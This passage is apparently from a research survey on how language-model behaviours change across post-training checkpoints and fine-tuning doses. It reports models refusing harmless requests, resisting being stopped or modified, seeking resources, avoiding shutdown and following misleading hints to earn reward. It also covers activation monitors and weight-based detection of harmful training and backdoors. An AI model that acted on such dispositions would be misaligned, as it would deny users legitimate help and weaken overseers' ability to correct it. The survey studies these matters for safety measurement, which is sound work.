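Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether the boundaries one might expect between stages of post-training appear in a disposition that worries safety researchers. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The paper's benchmark has 76 tasks that invite a model to avoid shutdown, deceive people, copy itself or behave in similar ways.

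They ran the same tasks on 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think, from the end of SFT to the final release. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 1, and responses rated at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The table gives some of the results. "Switched on" means the model gave an instrumental response to a task at that checkpoint but not at the end of SFT.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | Tasks switched on since SFT | Tasks switched off since SFT |
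|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | | |
| DPO | 38.2% | 18 | 8 |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 22 | 6 |
| RLVR step 600 | 31.6% | 13 | 8 |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 10 | 12 |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% | 6 | 12 |
| Final RLVR | 11.8% | 3 | 13 |

The rate rose through DPO and early RLVR, then fell to less than half its starting value. A comparison of just the SFT and final models would have shown only the decline.

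The tasks did not all change together. Between SFT and DPO, 26 of the 76 tasks changed, and almost a third of those changed against the trend. At RLVR step 800, 22 tasks had a different result than at SFT, even though the overall rate was close to the SFT rate.

The overlap between checkpoints is also small. SFT had 19 instrumental responses and DPO had 29, with 11 tasks drawing one at both checkpoints. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, about seven would overlap by chance (19 × 29 / 76). The SFT results therefore help only a little in predicting which tasks drew an instrumental response after DPO.

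Some of this movement is surely noise. Each checkpoint gave one response per task, and many responses were hard to judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of the SFT responses, 64% of the DPO responses and 55% of those at step 200. A task rated near the cut-off could flip several times without any real change in the model. The cut-off also exaggerates the change. From SFT to the final model, the rate fell by 53%, but the average rating fell by only 26%, from 0.303 to 0.224.

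If each task that changed between SFT and DPO had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time. The figure is 2% for the 13 to 3 split between SFT and the final model. The final decline is therefore fairly secure, and the rise at DPO is less so. Whether the peak is at step 200 depends on how precise the measurements are. The rate also fell in the larger OLMo 3 32B Think, from 35.5% to 22.4%, with 17 tasks switching off and seven switching on.

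### Recall in OLMo 2

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked a plain capability through the same stages in an older model, OLMo 2 7B. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add some distracting words, and ask which task belongs to one of the names. The number of failures in 400 trials was:

| Base model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
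|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |

In OLMo 2, about 93% of the improvement came between the base model and the end of SFT. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read the right answer from the model's internal state) improved from 79% to 95% over the same stage, then levelled off. The data and code behind these figures are not yet public, so nobody else can check them.

Recall in OLMo 2 hardly changed after SFT, while the instrumental responses in OLMo 3 kept changing through DPO and RLVR. The comparison involves two models and very different tests, and Alparslan and colleagues had no base model in their series, so SFT may have changed the instrumental responses too. Still, the comparison suggests that a single "post-training" boundary would be in the wrong place for at least one of the two behaviours. The shift in authorship judgments that Laubrock found also came during SFT, so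 a bundle of isoglosses at that stage is plausible, but it would consist of only two.

A stage is a long stretch of training, so two behaviours that both change "at SFT" could change thousands of updates apart. Recall can still change after SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code, and its recall with ten names fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

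### Traits that rise with the reward

So far most changes look scattered, but there is good theoretical reason to expect some of them to coincide. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, along with everything else those answers have in common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to an experiment in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

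They describe the effect with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an answer, *T* its average over all answers, and *ω* the answer's new probability divided by its old one. One training step then changes the average by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*].

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait become more likely. The last term accounts for any change in the same answer's trait score after the step. It is zero for any trait scored from the text alone, because the text stays the same.

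For example, suppose a prompt includes a hint from the user, and a training step makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong answers 0.8 times as likely.

| Answer | Share before | *ω* | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Correct, disagrees with the hint | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees with the hint | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

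Agreement with the hint rises from 50% to 56%, although only correct answers earned a reward. The covariance is 0.06, which equals the increase. If agreement had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, it would have stayed at 50%.

Soubki and colleagues ran such an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or training included no hints, changing the hint had almost no measured effect.

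The questions had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half of the time helps a model that can't do the sum. Following that hint was an effective way to earn the reward, which makes it more of a shortcut than a side effect like the foxes' ears. The result for a map of checkpoints is the same, though, because rewarded accuracy and deference to the user rise in the same run.

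In a second experiment, they trained a model on school maths problems and tracked 15 features of its internal state, chosen by how strongly each correlated with reward at the start. Positively correlated features generally rose, negatively correlated ones generally fell, and uncorrelated ones mostly stayed near their starting level. The rises and falls levelled off together after about three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a bundle, although the researchers picked ten of the features because they expected them to move.

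The Price equation is an accounting identity, so its close fit to the data doesn't show that traits usually change together. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it can't forecast a training run. It does imply that two traits change in the same update if both are correlated with whatever that update makes more likely. A different reward could therefore change a different set of traits in the same starting model.

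Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found a similar contrast between training methods. They trained two base models on identical data, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
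| SciQ (science questions) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised this model's scores on all eight benchmarks and those of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven. SFT raised most of the maths scores and lowered most of the others. Shi and colleagues traced the broad gains to a small set of internal features that mattered on every task. Switching these features off worsened the trained model's performance, and amplifying them improved the base model's, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the features contribute to the gains.

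Some of the shared gain may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options, so the base model's 20.1% is about what guessing would give. Learning the format would still create a real bundle, because every test that requires it would improve at once.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

The most extensive evidence that capabilities are correlated comes from comparing finished models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, a data page from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of the 17 benchmarks it covers, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the others. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

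Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If *p* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, this main component accounts for a share of

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*.

With 17 benchmarks and *r* = 0.73, the share is 75%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would still be 1/17, or 6%, and with only five uncorrelated benchmarks it would be 20%, so a share is hard to interpret without the number of benchmarks.

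Published estimates of how much variation in benchmark scores a single factor explains differ widely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% for the general factor in human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds that up to three factors explain more than they would in random data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an older analysis of 29 models that also found three factors, the largest of which accounted for only a third of the shared variation.

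The choice of tests matters as much here as it does for a boundary. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models tasks from human psychology, such as word fluency and list learning, and the main component of their scores explained only 39% of the variance. That component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, so much of what the tasks had in common was that bigger models did better. Even the 90% result depends on which tests were selected. In the paper that reported it, the code generation test correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among the five benchmarks.

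A factor can also explain a high share of the variance while its meaning remains unclear. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a main component that explained 79% of the variance, but its structural and predictive validity tests gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks. The paper also notes that principal components absorb some benchmark-specific noise, which makes the shared part look larger than it is.

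### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common factor into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It uses models tested on several of the benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics and compares the approach to item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each benchmark has its own S-curve relating the index to the expected score, and some curves are steeper than others.

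Behaviours that follow a single scale need not change together as a bundle. For example, three hypothetical benchmarks could have equally steep curves but midpoints at 100, 120 and 140 on the index.

| Index of the model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 120 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 100% | 98% | 50% |

All three benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and one number predicts every score, but the scores pass one half at different models. Similarly, villages along a road can form a perfect dialect continuum, where distance along the road predicts how people speak but there is no boundary anywhere. The general factor is evidence that capabilities develop in a similar order in different models, as Liu and colleagues found for their 91 tasks, but it doesn't show that they develop at the same time.

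The factor is also less informative about neighbouring versions than about models far apart. In *benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general level and an independent quirk with a standard deviation of 1. If the general levels have a standard deviation of 2, two benchmarks correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Among similar models, where the standard deviation of the general levels might be 0.5, the same two benchmarks correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the common factor explains much less of the variation in scores.

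Removing general capability from benchmark scores can reveal differences between developers. Epoch AI did this for 39 benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and named the remaining dimension after Anthropic's Claude models.

One of Gregory Lewis's two criticisms of the index, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, is that its intervals come from modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This matters for bundles because stretching the scale can push the points where benchmarks cross closer together or further apart, though it can't change their order. Training steps are therefore a safer axis for measuring how closely changes cluster.

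Lewis also objects that benchmarks depend on the models they measure, because designers write new tests with current models in mind. Progress on several benchmarks may therefore speed up at the same time because the benchmarks share a flaw. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their models appear more capable than they are. If a developer prepares a model for ten well-known benchmarks before a release, scores on those ten may well improve together while skills they don't test stay the same.

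### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, such as adding numbers, and a disposition is something it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as refusing a request. On the available evidence, capabilities seem to correlate with each other more than dispositions do, at least across finished models.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, provide the best comparison for dispositions. They argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also learn accidental cues from each chunk. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search looked for five such misplaced behaviours in seven models. The figures below are the percentages of the search's final outputs that showed each behaviour.

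| Behaviour | Tülu 3 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Ignoring feelings | 100 | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 |
| Wrongly contradicting | 85 | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Needless code | 47 | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Needless maths | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

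Ranking the models on each behaviour and comparing the rankings in pairs gives ten correlations, from −0.51 to 0.51. Their median is 0.07, compared with Epoch AI's median of 0.73 for benchmarks. For example, wrongly contradicting people and bringing in needless maths are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04. The OLMo 3 results are consistent with this, since even tasks written to measure a single disposition switched both on and off.

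The difference may arise because developers want every capability to improve, and more computing power helps with most of them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that scores across its whole evaluation suite kept improving as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning. Dispositions have no common direction of improvement. A developer may want fewer refusals but more corrections of users' mistakes, and adjusts each with its own data.

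The gap between 0.07 and 0.73 probably overstates the contrast, though. Seven models is a small sample, and the search measured how easily it could find failures, not how often ordinary users meet them. Measures of dispositions are also noisier than capability benchmarks, which average over hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. The OLMo 3 study had 76 tasks and judges who often disagreed. If half of the variation in each measurement is noise, two traits that truly correlate at 0.7 will show a correlation of only 0.35.

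There are also exceptions on both sides. Deference to hints rose along with rewarded accuracy in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, and a model's recall fell while it trained on code. Whether a behaviour is a capability or a disposition may matter less than whether it shares a skill, an answer format or a reward with other behaviours.

Comparisons between finished models do not show when the changes happen. To find out, someone would have to run equally reliable tests of both kinds on the same closely spaced checkpoints and compare how tightly the crossing points cluster. Existing studies of training runs have found small bundles, such as the sums that require carrying, and a burst of change at the very start. Apart from that burst, they have found little sign that most behaviours change together at any one checkpoint.

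## How sharp is the line between one fine-tune and the next?

Researchers can build a continuum of fine-tunes by varying only the amount of one kind of example, then survey the whole range, whereas in an ordinary training run they have to find changes wherever they occur. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with harmful medical advice to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

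### Building the series

Kaplan used 6,000 medical questions that each had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Every fine-tune received the same questions and the same amount of training, but the percentage of harmful answers, or dose, varied from 0% to 100%. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, at eleven doses, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase, at four. Each fine-tune started from the original model rather than from the previous dose, so the versions are not successive checkpoints of one training run.

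The fine-tunes then answered three sets of questions that had nothing to do with medical advice:

- Self-interest: does the model turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions, each in one wording)

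Another language model judged whether each reply was aligned, meaning it gave the answer Kaplan had designated as good. Drift is the difference in percentage points between a fine-tune's share of aligned replies and that of the 0% fine-tune. The unmodified model would have been a poor reference, because training on even correct advice can change a model. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical answers alone.

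Every model answered every question twice, which gave Kaplan a null test, since two samples from an unchanged model should show no drift. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance.

The smallest change the test could detect depended on the model's starting point. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little, so the test could detect a drift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the smallest detectable drift was about 8 points. On the small set of harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

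### One set of weights, two curves

These are the drifts on self-interest, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

| Dose | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The boundary depends on how the tester runs the model as well as on its weights, just as a speaker who switches between *Appel* and *Apfel* can end up on either side of the isogloss. With reasoning on, no dose up to 75% produced a detectable drift. Someone with only this curve would draw a line between 75% and 90%, and might conclude that the model resists harmful training until nearly all the answers in the data are harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted further at every dose, and the curve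 has no obvious place for a line.

The details of both curves are uncertain. The drift of 4.7 points at 25% is too small for the test to detect reliably, so the curve without reasoning could begin to fall anywhere below 50%. Kaplan also tested the 75% fine-tune without reasoning in two later experiments, where it drifted 20.9 and 22.9 points instead of 30.4. With reasoning on, Kaplan tested most doses on different servers from the 0% fine-tune, and the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. This variation is too small to explain the drop at 90%, but large enough to hide a small drift before it. Kaplan trained only one model each at 90%, 95% and 99%, though their results agree.

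The apparent threshold is not especially steep, either. Between 75% and 90%, the curve with reasoning falls by 7.5 points, or 0.5 per point of dose. The curve without reasoning falls slightly faster between 50% and 75%, at 0.6 per point of dose. The reasoning curve starts falling later and covers a small range, so most of its total change fits into one short stretch.

If the line is drawn where half the answers are aligned, its position depends on the model and on whether it uses reasoning. Qwen crosses the line at a dose of roughly 93% without reasoning but never crosses it with reasoning, since 84.5% of its answers are still aligned at a dose of 100%. Llama crosses it at a dose somewhere below 75%, largely because only about 63% of its answers were aligned to begin with.

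### Why reasoning flattens the curve

At the 75% dose, a little reasoning hid most of the drift, which fell from 20.9 points to 4.7 when Kaplan cut the model off after 256 tokens of reasoning. At the 100% dose, the same amount of reasoning roughly halved the drift, from 39.8 points to 20.4. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, or of one stock sentence repeated, also seemed to remove some of the drift, but this result is much less certain.

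At 75%, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model was apparently not hiding plans to misbehave. Kaplan offers three other explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Finally, reasoning raises every fine-tune towards 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences.

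Converting the percentages into odds gives a rough test of this ceiling effect. With reasoning on, the 0% fine-tune gave 96.6% aligned answers, which is odds of about 28 to 1. At the 100% dose, the odds were about 5.5 to 1, so they had fallen by a factor of 5.2. The same calculation for the other doses gives:

| Dose | Fall in odds, reasoning on | Fall in odds, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
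| 75% | 1.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 3.9 times | 6.7 times |
| 100% | 5.2 times | 8.9 times |

At the highest dose, the ceiling explains much of the contrast between the two curves. It can't explain the flat stretch, because at 75% the factors are still 1.4 and 5.3. Even if a difference between servers had hidden 3 more points of drift there, the first factor would rise only to 2.3.

In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked the question again, which may have flattened the curve a little more. In a later experiment that cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% fine-tune showed a detectable drift of 4.4 points.

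### Did the three question sets change together?

Without reasoning, oversight moved less than self-interest. It had drifted only 2.8 points at a dose of 50%, then 10.1 at 75% and 17.2 at 100%. The model's advice on new medical questions changed earlier, with harmful answers rising from 8% at a dose of 25% to 25% at 50% and 54% at 100%. One way to compare the behaviours is to ask at what dose each had completed half of its full change. Drawing straight lines between the tested doses gives these estimates:

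| Behaviour, reasoning off | Dose at half of the full change |
|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 53% |
| Self-interest | 60% |
| Oversight | 70% |
| Harmful requests | 77% |

The last figure comes from an AI judge that graded replies from 1 to 7. The estimates are too rough to establish the order in which the behaviours changed, especially for oversight, where the total change was only about twice the smallest detectable change. But each behaviour changed over a large part of the dose range, and the changes overlapped, so the pattern is closer to a loose bundle of gradual changes than to sharp lines at scattered points.

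An average over many behaviours can miss such a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour with reasoning on and compared the 0% and 100% fine-tunes. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. Kaplan chose these two for the main study because they had moved most, and wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, the self-interest drift was 12 points. A smaller drift is to be expected when the largest effects are selected for retesting.

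The distance between a question and the training data may explain part of the difference between question sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured this distance in the original model's internal representation. Questions closer to the training data got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If that holds here, a survey of distant questions would find the boundary at a higher dose, or not at all.

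Kaplan's results come from two small models and from drift that the experimenter caused deliberately. A second subject, risky financial advice, moved self-interest by 41 points in Llama but by only 6 in Qwen with reasoning on, and the smaller figure is indistinguishable from noise when replies that took no position are excluded. AI judges also rated the questions 6 out of 7 for resembling test questions. Answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than the others, but the study could not rule out that a model would behave differently with real users.

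### Readings from inside the model

Kaplan also measured the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. The method comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, and has three steps:

1. Give the original model instructions that encourage a trait, such as power-seeking, and others that discourage it, and record the activations at one layer.
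2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that represents the trait.
3. Run each fine-tune on 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved in that direction.

The table compares two of these readings with self-interest drift in Qwen. Each figure is a percentage of the change between the 0% and 100% fine-tunes.

| Dose | Power-seeking reading | Harmlessness reading | Drift, reasoning off | Drift, reasoning on |
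|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 54% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 81% | 35% | 7% |
| 75% | 71% | 101% | 71% | 10% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 84% | 72% |

The power-seeking reading rose steadily and roughly matched behaviour without reasoning. The harmlessness reading passed half of its total change much earlier, but that change was the smallest of any trait in Kaplan's table, so its percentages are the noisiest.

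A map drawn from the model's internal readings would put its most prominent line somewhere else, however. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model more self-interested, and that shift was about twice as large as the one harmful content then added. Nghiem and colleagues saw a similar problem in two of their Llama fine-tunes, which had moved about equally far along the main direction of change but gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. The full set of seven readings could tell such cases apart, and a monitor using them raised an alarm no later than the behavioural test in 20 of 24 harmful runs.

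Other researchers have reported internal changes in models whose behaviour still looked normal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misaligned replies appeared when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice and 75% for code. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was already noticeably more active at 5%. Their grader counted only clearly malicious, illegal or unethical replies, which may have raised the percentage at which misalignment appeared in the model's behaviour.

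*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) gives an exact dose for each of the two boundaries. Its method detected harmful training data from activations at a dose of 1%, while harmful text first appeared at 7.5%. The 7.5% figure is weak because it came from 30 prompts and a rule that more than 5% of the replies had to be harmful, which meant at least two. A model with a true rate of 5% would give fewer than two harmful replies more than half the time. Kaplan's internal readings at 7.5% were also close to zero for most traits.

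Behaviour may lag behind the activations partly because the behavioural test is less sensitive. In Kaplan's 75% fine-tune, the gap between the power-seeking reading and self-interest drift was 61 percentage points with reasoning on and disappeared with reasoning off.

### A continuous trace in the weights

The weights themselves also change gradually with dose. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, compared fine-tunes without asking them a single question. They subtracted the original model's weights from those of each fine-tune, which leaves the update that training made. They then computed two reference updates. *C* is the average update from training only on answers that comply with harmful requests. *N* is the average from harmless training, half of it on refusals and half on ordinary chat, maths and code. For any new update,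 they found the non-negative amounts *c* and *n* that make *cC* + *nN* fit it best, and calculated

*s* = *c* / (*c* + *n*).

If *c* is 0.3 and *n* is 0.9, *s* is 0.25. The value of *s* shows where an update falls between the two references, but it isn't an estimate of the dose.

Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mixes of harmful and ordinary examples. They used 19 doses of harmful examples, from 0 to 100%, and trained ten fine-tunes per dose on each model, 760 in all. The rank correlation between dose and *s* ranged from 0.986 to 0.992 across the models. In matched runs with the same harmful prompts but refusals as the answers, *s* stayed much lower and generally fell as the number of harmful prompts grew. *s* therefore reflects what the model learned to do with the prompts, not just their presence. On its own, the share of harmful examples predicted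 92% to 97% of the variation in *s*, while their number predicted 61% to 76%.

One would expect some continuity, because each training step combines the adjustments from a batch of examples, so a mixed dataset initially pushes the weights in a mixture of two directions. The runs were also short, with 100 examples and 100 steps. But the order held with 10,000 varied examples, where the correlations for the two models tested were 0.979 and 0.992.

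The weight trace is a less precise guide to behaviour. Across 300 checkpoints, *s* correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with the success rate of attacks designed to extract harmful answers. *s* also measures only the kind of change that the references represent. When Bao and colleagues looked for models trained to misbehave only after a trigger word, *s* did worse than chance until they added a reference for that behaviour. A dialect survey that leaves out a kind of feature has the same weakness.

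Bao and colleagues also tried CANARY, which separated harmful from harmless fine-tunes only moderately well. It scored between 0.66 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Parekh reported 1.000 on the paper's main model. Bao's team had adapted the method to their own setup, which may explain part of the difference.

### Do other dose series look the same?

The closest parallel to Kaplan's two curves comes from changing the wording of the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every dose of insecure code up to 90%. They then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers like code, which resembled the training data.

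| Dose of insecure code | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The average rose with every increase in dose, as it did for Qwen without reasoning, but GPT-4o had made most of its change by 20%, where Qwen had barely begun to change. On some individual questions, though, misalignment peaked at a middle dose and then declined, while on others it appeared abruptly above a certain dose. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Kaplan's smooth curves are averages over 30 questions, so they could hide similar jumps.

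Ouyang, T and Jin's *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) offers weaker support for a late threshold. They trained GPT-4o on five ratios of correct to incorrect answers in four fields. In their graphs, moral alignment got noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the answers were incorrect, and for code it did not get noticeably worse at any ratio. They contradict themselves, though, calling the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant in one passage and reporting a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned replies in another.

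A behaviour does not always increase with the dose. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of obsolete and current bird names could adopt a 19th-century manner more often than models trained on either kind alone, probably because the contrast made it clearer what the old names were associated with. A map of such a series would need two lines, one where the behaviour appears and another where it disappears.

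Other thresholds do not depend on the scoring rule. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could reproduce details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million weights reproduced almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of them at 40%. For a model with 70 million weights, accuracy stayed near zero up to 25%, and training 16 times as long at 20% made no real difference. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so exact-match scoring did not create it.

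Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. A small model reduces its total loss most by learning from the web text, until the biographies become common enough to be worth the capacity they use. Dispositions may differ from facts in this respect, because a model can presumably become more self-interested without storing much new information, while remembering hundreds of thousands of biographies takes up a lot of capacity.

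## How precisely can a change be located?

Nobody can locate a change in a training run more precisely than the gap between two saved checkpoints. Dialectologists face the same limit with the communities they survey. *Studies in Area Linguistics* describes how they outline every surveyed community on a "honeycomb grid" and draw an isogloss segment by segment between neighbouring cells, although the feature may end anywhere between the two communities.

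The handbook also contrasts a German postal survey of about 40,000 places with the *Linguistic Atlas of France*, for which one fieldworker visited 639 communities. The German places were roughly 4 kilometres apart and the French ones roughly 30, but the French fieldworker could ask more than 1,500 questions and hear the answers himself. A tester with a fixed budget makes a similar choice between testing more checkpoints and using more test items on each.

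Researchers often double the distance from one checkpoint to the next, because models change fastest early in training. *The Ignition Index* (2026) used 19 Pythia checkpoints spaced roughly in this way, and a change-point program placed a jump in one internal measure at step 256. The previous checkpoint was at step 128, so the jump happened somewhere in those 128 steps. A jump between the last two checkpoints, at steps 64,000 and 143,000, could only have been located to within 79,000 steps. The program could not have dated a jump that late correctly, because its settings required at least three checkpoints on each side of a change, which excluded everything after step 32,000, or more than three quarters of training.

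The Olmo 3 checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) jump from step 512,000 to step 1,024,000, a gap of more than a third of the first pretraining stage. Anyone who finds a change in that gap can test the checkpoints in between, since the developers released them.

### Seventy-six tasks

Closely spaced checkpoints are of little use if the score at each one is too noisy. Alparslan and colleagues tested each of their 16 OLMo 3 checkpoints on only 76 tasks, so sampling error may explain the peak in instrumental responses at RLVR step 200.

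If two checkpoints each give a certain response with probability *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 76, the standard error of the difference is 7.7 percentage points. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of samples to pass that threshold, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The minimum detectable change is therefore about 22 points.

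Neighbouring checkpoints in the series differ by at most about 13 points. The rate rose by 12 points just before the peak and fell by 8 just after it. Across the ten checkpoints from DPO to step 450, the rate averaged 38%. If the true rate had been 38% at all ten, the highest of ten independent readings would still average about 47%, and slightly less for readings that share tasks. The observed peak was 46%, so the data fit a plateau about as well as a peak.

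Alparslan and colleagues also fitted two straight lines that meet at step 200. They chose that step because it had the highest reading, so the fit supports the claim that readings declined afterward but can't confirm where the decline began.

Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 1,400 tasks per checkpoint. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example of detecting a 3-point difference under more favourable assumptions about noise.

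A tester can locate a steep change, such as a bundle, much more precisely than a gradual one, such as the middle of a continuum, because the error in position is roughly the error in the score divided by the slope. In the crossing-point model, the average score on the broad set rises by about 0.08 points per step near its midpoint, and the score on the selected items by about 0.7. With 76 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the error in position is about 70 steps for the broad set and 8 for the selected items.

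### Pairing the same items

The calculation above treats the two checkpoints as if they had answered different tasks. When they answer the same ones, the tester can compare them task by task. Let *u* be the share of items that switch in one direction and *v* the share that switch in the other. The standard error of the difference becomes

√((*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²)/*n*).

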